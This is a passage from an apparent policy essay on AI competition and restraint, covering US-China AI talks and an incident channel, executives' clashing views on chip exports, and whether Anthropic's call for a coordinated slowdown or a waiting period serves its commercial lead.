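An American law would not bind Chinese companies, and Amodei wants the United States to seek an agreement with China while continuing to restrict China's supply of chips. After a summit in September, the US government announced regular talks with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Amodei praised the channel in his November essay.

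Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks mentioned this.

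None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. The Montreal Protocol pressed countries to join by restricting trade with those that didn't, and neither government has announced anything similar for AI. But an incident channel could make each side less likely to mistake the other's accident for an attack, and officials who talk regularly may find it easier to negotiate limits later. The talks are also modest evidence that China's leaders don't regard every restraint on AI as a trick.

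American executives disagree about how to deal with China, and their positions match their interests. Amodei wants to keep restricting chip exports, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang sells the chips. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh says the two have disagreed about China and open models all year. Both men could be sincere, but each would probably take the same position if he were thinking only of his shareholders.

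### Does a slowdown protect the leader?

As Karpf pointed out, Anthropic was winning when Amodei called for a slower pace. It was profitable, ahead of OpenAI and preparing to sell shares. A leading company has a commercial reason to favor a slowdown. If it is three months ahead and everyone's work then takes twice as long, its lead grows to six months. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He meant this as reassurance, but a company protecting its lead would want the same thing.

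Support from a company that is behind can be just as ambiguous. Altman and Musk might support limits because they fear AI, or because they hope that limits on the strongest models would give them time to catch up. Who benefits depends on how the limit is designed. A rule that slows every company equally keeps them in the same order, while a waiting period that begins when a company advances the frontier falls first on the leader. Anthropic's commercial interest in proposing such a waiting period is therefore weaker than Karpf's observation suggests.

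OpenAI's charter, quoted by Felstead, commits Altman's company to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful project with compatible values if that project comes close to building AGI first. By late 2026, Anthropic was ahead by some accounts and publicly agreed with Altman about the need to slow down, but OpenAI was still competing with it. OpenAI could say that Anthropic is not close enough to AGI or not careful enough, and because OpenAI would be the judge of both, the promise restrains it very little.

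Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, so the companies may soon have to take a position on a binding law. If Anthropic lobbied for a 90-day wait that affected its own models first, and kept doing so after a competitor overtook it, a wish to protect its lead would be a poor explanation for the lobbying. Lobbying to shorten the wait to 14 days, or to replace stricter state laws with a weaker national one, would suggest that profit mattered more.
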